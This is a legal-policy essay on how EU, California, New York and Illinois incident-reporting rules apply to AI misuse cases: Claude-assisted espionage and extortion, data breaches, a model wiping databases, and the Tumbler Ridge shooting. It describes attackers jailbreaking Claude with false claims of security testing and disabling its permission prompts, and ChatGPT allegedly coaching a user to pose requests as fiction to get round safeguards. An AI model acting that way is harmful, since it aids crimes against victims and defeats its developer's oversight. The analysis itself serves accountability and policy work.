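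### What the espionage cost

To meet the states' threshold, even an unsupervised cyberattack must risk more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic reported no injuries from the espionage and did not estimate the value of what the group stole. If the four possible intrusions counted as one incident, they would have to cost more than $250 million each on average to exceed $1 billion.

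Trade secrets can count towards that figure, but the law refers to "damage to, or loss of" property, and a company still has the files a spy copied. It would have to show that the secrets had lost their value, which might not be clear for years. A report is therefore very unlikely on the narrow reading of "materialization", under which the harm itself must pass the threshold.

The wide reading requires only some harm, provided the risk was large enough. GTG-1002's targets included chemical manufacturers and financial institutions, where sabotage could do great damage. Anthropic also found signs that the group had passed continuing access to other teams. But the group was collecting information, and the possibility that someone would later use the access for sabotage seems too remote to be a "foreseeable and material" risk of losses on that scale. Under either reading, a company could reasonably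 decide not to report, even if it thought the supervision had been meaningless.

### The extortion campaign disclosed in August 2025

GTG-1002 failed against most of its targets. A criminal whom Anthropic calls GTG-2002 did much more visible harm. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the criminal used Claude Code to break into organisations' networks, steal data and threaten to publish it. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The stolen material included medical records, bank details, US social security numbers, government credentials and documents subject to US export controls on weapons technology.

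Claude read the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, then wrote ransom notes that appeared on their machines at start-up. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, due within 48 to 72 hours, though Anthropic says they occasionally exceeded $500,000. The criminal relied on the threat of exposure instead of encrypting the victims' systems, as ransomware gangs usually do.

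Anthropic banned the accounts, began building a classifier for this kind of activity and shared technical details with partners. It did not report whether anyone paid. The Japan Times (2025) attributes the same figures to Anthropic, so it does not independently confirm them.

The state definition lists extortion and theft beside cyberattacks, so GTG-2002's crimes qualify on that point. The requirement that no human meaningfully supervise the model is harder to meet. Claude did make important decisions, including how to get into networks and which data to take. A simulated extract in Anthropic's report also shows that the attacker had turned off the tool's requests for permission to act. But when Anthropic compared the two campaigns in November 2025, it wrote that humans were "very much still in the loop" in GTG-2002's. Someone who directs an attack in that way is supervising it, even if he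 has turned off those requests.

#### The gap between the demands and $1 billion

If all 17 victims had paid $500,000, the criminal would have collected $8.5 million, less than 1% of the states' $1 billion threshold. A few demands were higher, but even if every victim had paid ten times as much, the total would have been $85 million. To exceed $1 billion, the victims would have had to lose about $59 million each on average, or the criminal would have needed more than 2,000 victims who each paid $500,000.

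Extortion victims also pay to investigate the break-in, rebuild systems and notify the people whose data they lost, and some pay fines or settle lawsuits. It is doubtful that all of these costs count as damage to "property", and even if they do, they would have to average tens of millions of dollars per victim to meet the legal threshold.

#### Whether 17 victims make a single incident

Because the threshold applies to a single incident, a company would also have to decide whether it may add the victims' losses together. GTG-2002's campaign could reasonably be treated as one incident, since one criminal carried it out within about a month, with one tool and one file of standing instructions, and Anthropic investigated it as one operation.

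The case for counting 17 incidents is stronger. The criminal chose targets opportunistically, by scanning the internet for vulnerable systems, and sent each victim a separate demand based on its finances. SB 53 also describes the model's conduct in terms of crimes such as extortion and theft, and threatening 17 organisations would ordinarily be 17 extortions. The word "single" must rule out adding some harms together, and harms from separate crimes against unconnected victims seem the clearest example.

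The answer makes no difference in this case, because both $8.5 million and the individual demands are far below the threshold. It could matter a great deal when one break-in exposes many organisations, as happened in several of the 2026 cases.

#### One break-in with many victims

Companies often keep their data with a software provider, so a hacker who breaks into the provider can reach its customers too. Anthropic describes several such attacks by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and threatening to leak it. One broke into a provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. Another used Claude to speed up the work and took data from thousands of organisations through a different provider.

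Each of these looks much more like a single incident than GTG-2002's campaign does, because the customers' losses all come from one intrusion. The sums are also closer to the threshold. With 200 customers, the average loss would have to exceed $5 million, but with slightly more than 2,000, an average of $500,000 would be enough. Anthropic does not estimate the customers' losses, and stolen data does not necessarily cost every owner nearly that much.

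The affiliates also supervised the model less closely. They typically set a general goal, such as retrieving data from a broad set of targets, and let the model examine each system, write programs and repeat the process until it finished. Anthropic observes that the operator very often may not have understood the systems involved. A prosecutor could argue that a person who does not understand what a model is doing cannot meaningfully oversee it. That argument seems stronger than any available against GTG-1002's operators. The company could still respond that people chose the goals and used the results.

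On the known facts, these breaches would probably not be reportable on the narrow reading, because nobody has shown losses above $1 billion. On the wide reading, they are the strongest candidates for reporting among the documented cyber cases, but the model must also be large enough. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models. The attackers in the September 2026 cyber cases used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, some of which may be below the states' threshold of 10^26 operations.

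The affiliates also stole customers' keys for Anthropic's service and used them to run later attacks. Using a stolen key is not "unauthorized access" to a model's weights, because the key only lets its holder send requests, but it would have counted as unauthorized use under New York's original definition.

### The same campaigns under the EU test

The EU definition has no $1 billion threshold and does not exclude attacks that humans supervise, but it does require actual harm. GTG-1002's failed attempts against roughly 26 organisations caused none, so they were not serious incidents, though the successful intrusions might have been. If one of those intrusions qualified, a signatory to the Code of Practice would probably have to include data on the failed attempts in its report, as near misses from the same campaign.

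#### The model's part in the harm

The narrow reading of "incident", which requires something to go wrong with the model, would not help Anthropic much here. Both attackers falsely claimed to be doing authorised security testing and got help that Claude should have refused. GTG-1002's individual tasks may have looked legitimate, but Anthropic describes what the group did as jailbreaking.

A provider could argue instead that the attackers would have succeeded without its model. This is more plausible for a well-resourced state group that relied mostly on ordinary open-source tools. But the Commission's draft guidance considers the harm "in its concrete form", meaning these victims and this data, and Klein told CyberScoop that the same work would have taken a team of about ten people. The argument would be even harder to make for GTG-2002, apparently one criminal, who would have had to break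 into the same 17 organisations in a month without help.

#### Stolen personal data

Either campaign is most likely to qualify as a breach of fundamental rights through data protection law, which gives health information extra protection. GTG-2002 took thousands of personal records, including medical ones. In such a case, the criminal handles the data unlawfully, and the victim may also have breached the law by failing to secure it, although a break-in alone does not prove this.

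A provider could reply that the interference was too small in scale, or that a user's crime does not count. EU law must also apply to the data. The social security numbers and export-controlled documents suggest that at least some of GTG-2002's victims were American, and Anthropic has not listed the victims' countries for either campaign. For GTG-1002, it is unclear how much of the stolen data was personal. In one intrusion Anthropic describes, the group took user account details and encoded passwords from a technology company, but it is unclear whether that company had many European users.

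Most of these doubts don't apply to a case from 2026. Anthropic found a French-speaking activist who used Claude against European political parties, media and think tanks, and against the software companies that serve them. The activist took about 140,000 records from a platform for managing political campaigns. The records included people's political opinions, which EU law also gives extra protection. If those people were in the EU, the number and sensitivity of the records would make the case for a report much stronger than it is for GTG-2002's known thefts. It would still be unclear whether "infringement" includes what a hostile user does.

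#### Disruption of infrastructure and loss of property

Hospitals, emergency services and government bodies can all provide essential services, so some of GTG-2002's victims may have been critical infrastructure. As far as is known, the attack did not seriously and irreversibly disrupt them, because the criminal copied data and left the systems running. If an ambulance service had shut down its computers in response and a patient had died as a result, the word "indirectly" could have made the incident reportable. Anthropic reported no such shutdown or death. It also reported no disruption from GTG-1002, which was a spying campaign, and spies generally try to avoid being noticed.

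Operators linked to ShinyHunters claimed that they could remotely control the current in electric-vehicle chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers. Unless they used that control and caused one of the listed harms, the claim would be evidence of a serious risk but not of a serious incident.

JadePuffer could produce a different result. The model encrypted more than 1,300 configuration records, deleted the originals and wiped entire databases, according to Business Standard. ITPro reports that the encryption key was essentially random, so the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying. On the Commission's reading, the same attack on a hospital without working backups would clearly be an irreversible disruption. The actual victim is unnamed. If it did not provide an essential service, the remaining question would be whether a destroyed database is "property". If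 it is, the harm would easily count as serious, because the owner can no longer use the database.

#### What a signatory would do

A signatory to the Code of Practice has less room for these arguments, because the Code sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, which Article 3(49) does not list as a harm. GTG-2002's thefts from government and healthcare bodies are hard to describe as anything but serious breaches, and Claude was plainly involved. GTG-1002's intrusions into major technology companies and government agencies are nearly as clear. A cautious signatory would report both campaigns, while a company outside the Code could more easily wait for evidence that one of the four harms had occurred in the EU.

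| Campaign | EU AI Act | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002: failed attempts | No report on their own | No report |
| GTG-1002: up to four successful intrusions | Report likely for Code signatories; otherwise uncertain | Report unlikely: people approved the main steps and no loss above $1 billion is known |
| GTG-2002: data theft and extortion from at least 17 victims | Report likely for Code signatories; otherwise arguable if the stolen health data came under EU law | No report: a person directed the attack, and $500,000 from each victim would total $8.5 million |
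| 2026: one break-in at a software provider that exposes many customers | Report likely for Code signatories; otherwise depends on the data stolen | Narrow reading: no report without losses above $1 billion. Wide reading: arguable if supervision was not meaningful |
| JadePuffer: a model destroys a victim's databases | Report likely if the victim provided an essential service and cannot restore its records | Report unlikely: little supervision, but one victim and no known loss near $1 billion |

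## An account is banned and violence follows

On 10 February 2026, in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar shot dead her mother and brother at home. She then killed five children and an education assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. About 25 others were injured, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months before the shooting over conversations about gun violence but had not told the police.

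OpenAI banned the account before any of the three laws' reporting duties applied, but those in SB 53 and the AI Act applied by the time of the killings. OpenAI's obligations would depend on which models she used. OpenAI has not disclosed this, so it is simplest to assume that the laws covered those models.

### What OpenAI knew in June 2025

In a letter of 26 February 2026 to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote that an automated system had detected Van Rootselaar's account (O'Leary, 2026). Human reviewers then considered whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to refer her to the police. They found a violation but no "credible and imminent planning", so OpenAI closed the account and did not refer her. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* reports that OpenAI banned the account for misuse "in furtherance of violent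 activities".

Van Rootselaar had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, and about a dozen OpenAI employees debated what to do, according to 444's *Hónapokkal azelőtt, hogy a 18 éves kanadai lövöldöző megölt nyolc embert* (2026), a Hungarian summary of *The Wall Street Journal*'s reporting. Some thought her messages pointed to real violence and urged managers to contact the Canadian authorities, but the managers declined. OpenAI says it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that needless police involvement can cause a family.

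Victims' families go further in their lawsuits, alleging that two employees who reviewed the account believed she posed a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting the authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). No court has ruled on that claim.

OpenAI has not published the conversations, and its lawyers are trying to keep thousands of her messages sealed. In September 2026 the US magazine *Mother Jones* printed what it said were extracts, without disclosing its sources. CityNews' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026) summarises them. One account was closed after she asked for advice on mass-killing scenarios set in a famous real shopping mall. On a second account, ChatGPT allegedly advised her to present her requests as fiction to get round its safeguards, then answered a "hypothetical"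 question about using a shotgun in a classroom. OpenAI had not responded to requests for comment on the extracts, but O'Leary confirms there was a second account, which the company found only after the killer's name became public.

### The ban

Nobody had been hurt when the account was banned in June 2025, so a company that banned it on the same facts today would not have to report it under EU, California or New York law. No report would be required even if the reviewers had been certain she was planning an attack.

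None of the three laws gives an account ban any legal status of its own. A ban is a company enforcing its terms of use, whether the customer sent spam or planned a massacre. For a signatory to the EU's Code of Practice, the ban is also monitoring data, which might belong in a later report as a near miss if a connected serious incident occurs.

A ban does matter as evidence of what the company knew and when. The families rely on the June decision to argue that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. After a killing, the record of a ban also lets a company quickly connect the attacker to its model, so it could hardly claim to have learned of the connection months later.

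### After the killings: the EU test

A single death satisfies the harm part of the EU definition, so a dispute would be about whether a model led to the deaths "directly or indirectly". The main public complaint, that OpenAI did not call the police, has little bearing on this because Article 3(49) concerns an incident or malfunctioning of the AI itself, not a manager's decision about whether to contact the police.

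The first account is weak evidence of causation, because OpenAI banned it eight months before Van Rootselaar's attack and the scenario that *Mother Jones* describes was set in a mall. The second account matters more, because the reported answer about a classroom is much closer to what she did and because ChatGPT, if it did show her how to evade its safeguards, malfunctioned even on the narrow reading of "incident".

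Under the Commission's draft guidance, one question is whether the harm "in its concrete form" would probably have happened anyway. OpenAI could argue that it would have, since the attacker may not have needed a chatbot to plan an attack at her local school. According to 444, police had visited her home several times over her mental health and had temporarily removed guns. Court documents describe her as "fascinated by firearms".

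However, advice can change who dies even if the attacker would have attacked anyway. A tip about weapons or crowded rooms might have affected how many people she shot, and long conversations that encouraged her could be an indirect cause even if they contained no tactics. British Columbia's privacy commissioner is investigating whether ChatGPT's responses could "influence behaviour", according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026), but OpenAI has asked a court to review the commissioner's order for documents. Outsiders also cannot compare the alleged shotgun advice with the attack. Narcity's *RCMP boss Duheme says it's still too soon to release details* reports that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) is withholding information about the guns while it investigates.

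A signatory to the Code needs only to suspect with reasonable likelihood that its model contributed, so it doesn't have to resolve all this before it reports. OpenAI had located both accounts by 15 February, when the FBI told Canadian investigators about them, according to CityNews' *Court documents reveal confusion around number of shooters in Tumbler Ridge killings* (2026). Police recorded in a March filing that OpenAI believed the accounts contained relevant information. Relevance to an investigation is a lower standard than causation. But if the published extracts are genuine, anyone at OpenAI who read the full conversations would have had good reason to suspect a link, and a report would probably have been due if the deaths had happened in the EU. If she had only described violent fantasies and ChatGPT had discouraged them, the case for a report would have been weak.

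### Deaths outside the EU

The deaths happened in Canada, and the AI Act does not specify whether its reporting duty covers deaths outside the EU. OpenAI's location does not exempt it, because Article 2 covers any provider that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based. Article 3(49) refers to the death of "a person" without requiring that person to be in the EU, and the reporting duty in Article 55(1)(c) has no territorial limit either.

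Article 73, the separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, requires providers to notify the member state "where that incident occurred", so it seems to be written for incidents in Europe. Article 55 has no such wording, and lawyers could use the difference either way. One side would argue that the legislature knew how to tie a report to a place and chose not to. The other would argue that the two articles share a definition, which must refer to European incidents in both. It could add that Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks "at Union level".

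The case for including foreign deaths seems slightly stronger. The AI Office needs reports to learn which models are dangerous, not to investigate murders, and a safeguard that failed for a user in British Columbia could also fail for one in Finland. A cautious signatory would therefore report, though a company that did not would have a respectable defence until the AI Office or the Court of Justice took a position.

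### Why the state definitions are not met

The shooting killed eight people and injured about 25. California's definition of catastrophic risk, which New York adopted, requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, so the narrow reading of "materialization" clearly excludes the shooting, even if every injury was serious. The wide reading does not cover it either, because the risk must still come from a model that does one of the things the definition lists. Van Rootselaar used guns, which are not among the listed weapons, and she carried out the murders herself.

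The alleged advice on evading safeguards gives a prosecutor another argument that the model was out of control. Loss of control of a frontier model is reportable if it causes even one death, and the threshold of 50 does not apply. A model that coaches a user past its developer's restrictions is arguably further out of control than one that a user has tricked. But ChatGPT would still have been answering its user's questions, so this argument has the same weakness as the claim that a jailbreak is a loss of control.

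The category for deceptive models fails more plainly, because a school shooting with ordinary guns is not evidence of a greater catastrophic risk.

### The gap in the 24-hour duty

The state laws' 24-hour duty to warn of an imminent risk of death would not have covered June 2025, because it applies only when there is a critical safety incident. Even if Van Rootselaar had told ChatGPT the name of the school, the gun she would use and the date, neither law would have required OpenAI to notify anyone.

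Even if the killings had counted as a critical safety incident, the duty would not have applied after the attack either, because the killer was dead and posed no further danger.

A court could try to close the gap by treating a planned attack as an incident that has begun. This reading fits the purpose of a 24-hour warning, which is most useful before anyone is hurt, but every category in the definitions except deception requires harm. It would also miss most of the threats that reviewers see, because one person with a gun does not create a catastrophic risk as the laws define it.

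Closing the gap would require a separate duty triggered by a credible threat to life. This duty should probably not be limited to frontier models, because a user who announces a shooting is equally dangerous whether he is using the company's largest model or its smallest.

### What else could require or permit a warning

US law generally permits a warning. The Stored Communications Act restricts when communications providers may hand over users' messages, but it allows, and does not require, a provider to disclose them to a US government body if it believes in good faith that an emergency threatens someone's life.

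The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to requiring a report. Its Article 18 requires hosting services, which store information for their users, to inform the authorities promptly if they suspect that a crime threatening someone's life has happened or is likely to happen. That threshold is much lower than California's or New York's. However, it is uncertain whether storing conversations makes a chatbot company a hosting service. Article 18 also directs warnings mainly to EU member states, so it is poorly suited to a case involving a user in Canada.

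#### OpenAI's own policy

In June 2025, OpenAI applied only its own referral policy, under which reviewers looked for a credible and imminent threat. The company has since loosened that test. O'Leary writes that the criteria now allow for users who never mention the target, means and timing of an attack, and that mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. She adds that if OpenAI found the June 2025 account today, it would refer it to the police.

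By her account, OpenAI began revising the criteria several months before the letter, and so before the shooting. The letter does not mention any review of accounts OpenAI had already banned. Such a review might have led OpenAI to alert the police in time, although nobody can know whether the police would have prevented the attack.

OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks on the thresholds of its automated systems. Solomon replied that he had not yet seen a detailed plan, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW.

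The policy is voluntary, and OpenAI can change it. SB 53 would not require the company to follow it, because the frontier AI framework that a large developer must follow concerns catastrophic risk. The act's ban on misleading statements also covers only catastrophic risk and the framework.

#### A duty like a psychotherapist's

The families, survivors, school district and provincial government have brought 41 lawsuits, which could produce a broader duty than any of the three AI laws. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California case that made psychotherapists responsible for protecting people their patients threaten. He argues that OpenAI had a similar duty because ChatGPT acted much like a therapist for some users, including Van Rootselaar. On 18 November 2026 OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss all the suits. It denies that it had a duty to warn the police, points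 out that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, and argues that the US Constitution protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books.

OpenAI's point about licensing is strong if the duty depends on membership in the profession, but weaker if it depends on a relationship with a dangerous person. Another difficulty for Stacey is that California's Civil Code limits a therapist's liability for failing to protect others to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. Fictional or hypothetical scenarios in a mall might not meet that test even if a therapist had heard them.

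#### Canada's Bill C-34

Justice Minister Sean Fraser threatened legislation soon after the shooting, and in June 2026 the government introduced Bill C-34, which would regulate social media and chatbots. The bill's first-reading text does not require chatbot companies to warn the police. Section 58 would require them to tell a new regulator what criteria they use, "if any", to decide when to notify the police that a user may kill or seriously injure someone. The words "if any" mean that a company could lawfully have no criteria. Companies would also have to disclose how many notifications they made, to which agencies and in what circumstances.

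Section 51 would require a chatbot to interrupt a conversation and direct the user to a human crisis service if the user expresses an intention to commit an act that could kill someone. This requirement might not have applied to Van Rootselaar's first account, because describing a violent scenario does not necessarily express such an intention.

The B.C. government (2026) criticises the bill mainly for lacking a reporting duty. The province had asked for a clear national threshold for reporting credible threats and says the bill falls short. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, has separately asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that AI companies can be held accountable.

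In *When Does An AI Chatbot Assistant Become A Regulated Chatbot?*, the law firm Osler expects the bill to cover general assistants. ChatGPT and Claude meet four of the five parts of the bill's definition, and the least certain part is whether a system can simulate a sustained human-like relationship. The bill was still before a House of Commons committee on 19 November 2026, according to CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026). Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says* reports that the minister responsible would accept reasonable amendments. Officials expected the bill to take a year to pass and the regulator another 18 months to set up, according to CNA's *Canada's move to rein in AI chatbots*, so even an amended version would not help for some time.

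### Whether companies should report the accounts they ban

The number of bans matters a great deal, but OpenAI has said little about it in this case. In his letter, O'Leary refers to hundreds of millions of users but does not say how many accounts were banned for violence or referred to the police. *The Wall Street Journal* found hundreds of users on the subject of poisons and biological weapons alone. Bill C-34 would produce a count of referrals, but it does not expressly require a count of bans.

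Even careful reviewers would raise many false alarms, because very few people who write about violence go on to commit it. Suppose, for illustration, that a company's classifiers flag 10,000 accounts a year for violence and that 10 of those users will attack someone. Reviewers who recognise 9 of the 10, and wrongly suspect only 5% of the rest, would report about 509 people to the police. Fewer than 2% of those people would be attackers. The others would include novelists, people in distress and teenagers testing the chatbot.

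The privacy objection does not depend on these numbers. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that people would be reluctant to have Google monitor and report on their emails, and that he sees little difference with a chatbot. Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, argues that AI companies already hold very sensitive information and have wide discretion over its use, and that requiring them to share it with the police would make this worse. The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* predicts that even the bill's disclosure rule will push companies to send the police private conversations that officers would otherwise need a judge's permission to see.

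The comparison with email is weaker than it looks, because an email provider carries messages between other people, while a chatbot company's product writes half of the conversation and may be giving the dangerous advice. OpenAI also already scans conversations and has employees read the worst of them, so a reporting duty would not introduce monitoring. Geist's side can fairly reply that giving a conversation to the state is a more serious intrusion than having a company read it, because the police can search homes and arrest people.

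The strongest reply to the false-alarm argument is that the police often know things the company does not. OpenAI could see Van Rootselaar's messages but presumably did not know that officers had removed guns from her home, and the police did not know about the messages. Either fact alone might justify little, but together they would have justified at least another visit. Still, a referral might have changed nothing, because the police already knew her and had intervened before.

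Setting the reporting threshold is much of the practical difficulty. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, supports bringing AI platforms into online safety law but told The Logic that the government would have to define the threshold "very narrowly". If companies were penalized for missing an attacker but not for a false alarm, they would have a strong incentive to report anyone whose activity raised concern.

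The loss of privacy also depends on who receives the report. A duty to name suspicious users to the police exposes individuals, most of them harmless, but a company can be required to tell an AI regulator how many accounts it banned for planning violence, and how many of those users came back, without exposing anyone. Reporting those figures would not have saved anyone in Tumbler Ridge, but a regulator that had them could have asked OpenAI, before a returning user killed eight people, how often banned users came back.

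## Deadlines, recipients and penalties

An attack that meets all the legal definitions can require a company to report separately to the EU's AI Office, to California and, from 1 January 2027, to New York and Illinois. The deadlines range from two to 15 days, and they do not all start from the same event. The last row of the table applies in all three states.

| | What starts the clock | Time limit | Who receives the report | Follow-up |
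|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Not specified | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Not specified |
| EU Code of Practice (signatories) | Awareness of the model's involvement in the incident | 2 days: serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. 5 days: serious cybersecurity breach. 10 days: death. 15 days: the other listed harms | AI Office and, as applicable, national authorities | Updates at least every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution |
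| California | Discovery of the incident | 15 days | Cal OES | Optional amended report |
| New York | A determination that an incident has occurred, or facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Optional amended report |
| Illinois | Facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | State emergency management agency and attorney general | Optional amended report |
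| Imminent danger (all three states) | Discovery that a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Police or another appropriate authority | Not specified |

The deadlines in the EU rows come from Measure 9.3 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which commits only signatories. They are outer limits, because signatories also promise to report without undue delay. A signatory that had all its facts on the first day and waited until the tenth could still have delayed too long. The Code also allows a later report in "exceptional circumstances", which it does not define. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence that a company has complied with the Act.

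Three of the four limits match those in Article 73 of the AI Act for high-risk systems. The Code added the fourth, five days for a cybersecurity breach. A breach has a shorter limit than a death, probably because authorities can still stop a breach from spreading. A company that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, could argue that its own timing was reasonable, but it would have to explain why the limits EU lawmakers set for the same harms in Article 73 were too short.

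The newest law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats California's four categories of critical safety incident, including the ambiguous phrase about "materialization", so the same misuse should qualify in all three states. The duty to report almost certainly starts on 1 January 2027, when the act as a whole takes effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) could be read as giving a later start, because it lists incident reports in a sentence that opens with 1 January 2028. The act applies that date only to the published safety framework and the independent audits, as does Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

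### Why the starting event can matter more than the number of days

Suppose a company finds an attacker's conversations in its logs, and its weapons experts then need 30 days to conclude that the model's help was expert-level and not publicly available. A signatory to the Code would have to report a death by day 10, because it knew on the first day that its model was involved. California's 15-day limit runs from "discovering" the incident, so the report is due on day 45 if that means confirming every element of the definition. Under the 72-hour limit in New York and Illinois, the report is due on day 3 if the first facts supported a reasonable belief, but could be due as late as day 33 if they did not.

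The event that starts the Code's deadlines suits companies that make models and may know little about how people use them. Under Article 73, the deadline for reporting a death starts when the provider becomes aware of the serious incident itself. A model developer might read about a poisoning weeks before anyone connects the poisoner to its chatbot, and the Code's deadline would not run during those weeks.

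New York gives a company 72 hours to report from either a determination or learning enough for a reasonable belief, without specifying that the earlier event counts. A company could claim that it may choose the later one, but a court would probably reject that reading because it would make the reasonable-belief test pointless. Illinois avoids this ambiguity by using only the reasonable-belief test.

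None of the laws specifies whose knowledge starts the deadline. Courts ordinarily treat what employees learn in the course of their work as known to the company, so the deadline could start running when a content reviewer reads the conversation, before any manager hears of it. An automated flag that nobody has opened is less likely to start it, because "learning" and "discovering" both suggest a person who understands what has happened.

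A company that never looks for misuse may never trigger a reporting deadline. The state laws have no equivalent of the Code's commitment to follow police and media reports. But in California, a large developer's framework must cover how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. If a developer committed in its framework to search its logs after every reported chemical attack and then didn't, it would breach its duty to follow the framework, even though no reporting deadline had begun. New York's framework duty has the same content, while the Illinois one does not start until 2028.

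### A chemical attack discovered on 1 March 2027

In this hypothetical case, a company learns at 10 a.m. on 1 March 2027 that its model gave a user expert-level help with a chemical release that killed one person and seriously injured 60 in an EU city. The help was not available from public sources, and the company has signed the Code. The model took more than 10^26 operations to train and is available in the EU, California and New York. It went on sale in the EU after 2 August 2025, so the AI Act's extra time for older models does not apply.

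The 61 casualties exceed the states' threshold, so the company must report even under the narrow reading of "materialization". It learns everything at once, so there is no dispute about when it discovered the incident.

| Deadline | What is due |
|---|---|
| 2 March, 10 a.m. | Warning to police or another suitable authority under the state laws, if the danger is still imminent |
| 4 March, 10 a.m. | Reports to New York's new office, and to the emergency management agency and attorney general in Illinois |
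| 11 March | Initial report to the AI Office |
| 16 March | Report to Cal OES |
| 8 April | First update to the AI Office, if the company filed on 11 March and the incident is unresolved |
| 60 days after resolution | Final report to the AI Office |

The EU deadline is based on the single death. If all the victims had survived, the company would have had 15 days to report, until 16 March. If the chemical had also damaged a water-treatment plant beyond repair, the EU report would have been due within two days, on 3 March, before the New York and Illinois reports.

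The company owes the 24-hour warning if the incident still "poses an imminent risk of death". It clearly does if the attacker is free and has more of the chemical. If police have arrested him and secured the site, the company might conclude that the danger has passed, but some of the 60 people in hospital may still be at risk of dying, and the laws don't require the risk to be to new victims. A warning could be useful even then, because the conversation may show doctors which chemical their patients were exposed to.

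The warning doesn't replace the full report. The US law firm Wiley reads New York's law as requiring both (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois warning as separate from the full report. California's provision has almost the same structure as New York's, so a company should assume it must do both there too.

#### Filing first and amending later

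By 4 March the company may still be reading thousands of messages, but the state forms are short, so it can file on what it knows. Under all three state laws, a developer "may" file an amended report if it discovers more, but it does not have to. If the company found on 20 March that the model had corrected the attacker's most serious mistake, it could leave its state reports as they were.

The Code requires signatories to send updates until they have resolved the incident. After an initial report on 11 March, updates would be due by 8 April and 6 May. The correction found on 20 March would go in the April update.

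Under the Code, an incident is resolved when the signatory has taken measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks, so an arrest would not resolve it. If the company finished strengthening its safeguards on 30 April, it would not owe the May update, and its final report would be due by 29 June. The company decides when it has done enough, but declaring the incident resolved too early would be risky if another user then got the same help.

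If the attacker struck a second city on 5 March, the company could cover both releases in its 11 March report. The Code allows signatories to report similar incidents together if they occur within the reporting period, but the first incident's deadlines still apply.

*Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the European law firm group act legal, notes that the Commission's reporting template has no field to mark a report as initial, intermediate or final. A company would have to make that clear elsewhere in the form.

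From 2027, California's longer limit will be of little use to a company with a public chatbot, because the same model will normally operate in New York too and the company will have to gather its facts within 72 hours. In this example, New York and Illinois could still learn of the attack 12 days before Cal OES.

### What happens to a report

No authority automatically passes a report to all the others. In California, the attorney general or Cal OES may send reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies", and Illinois has a similar list. Neither list expressly includes other states. New York's new office may share reports with "other governmental entities", a phrase broad enough to include Cal OES. The office must also consider sending them to New York's attorney general, who brings penalty cases. In Illinois, the attorney general receives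 every report directly.

Illinois, California and New York all exempt incident reports from their public records laws. When California and Illinois officials pass a report on, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. New York's office may consider these risks but doesn't have to. Under New York law, a report stays exempt from public records requests after the office shares it. States cannot control how federal law treats copies held by federal agencies, but federal law has its own exemptions for trade secrets and sensitive investigations.

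These exemptions prevent a journalist from getting the report by requesting it from the agency, but they probably do not stop a court from ordering the company to give its own copy to victims who sue. A company's lawyers will therefore draft the description of an attack with future litigation in mind.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act, on confidentiality, requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets, security interests and the conduct of investigations. Since 27 July 2026, the AI Office alone has overseen AI systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. If the chemical attacker had used the company's own chatbot, the company would deal mainly with the AI Office. National authorities would probably have a larger role if he had used another firm's product built on the company's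 model.

#### Annual summaries

The public will learn about state reports mainly from the agencies' anonymized annual summaries. A report filed in March 2027 would fall within California's second summary and New York's first, both due from January 2028. Illinois does not have to publish its first until 1 January 2029, nearly two years after the attack. New York and Illinois must also recommend any changes to the law in their summaries.

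The agencies will have difficulty keeping their summaries anonymous. Very few companies are known to train models above 10^26 operations, and anyone who had followed the news could identify an event from a mention of a chemical attack with 61 casualties. The agencies must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, so they may publish little more than a count. A count would still be useful, because a state that received no reports in a year of serious AI-assisted attacks would have reason to doubt that its definition was adequate or that companies were complying.

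Starting in January 2027, California's attorney general must publish a separate annual summary of reports from employees whom SB 53 protects as whistleblowers. The summary could give the first sign that employees believe their company should have reported an incident but didn't.

#### Reporting to a federal agency instead

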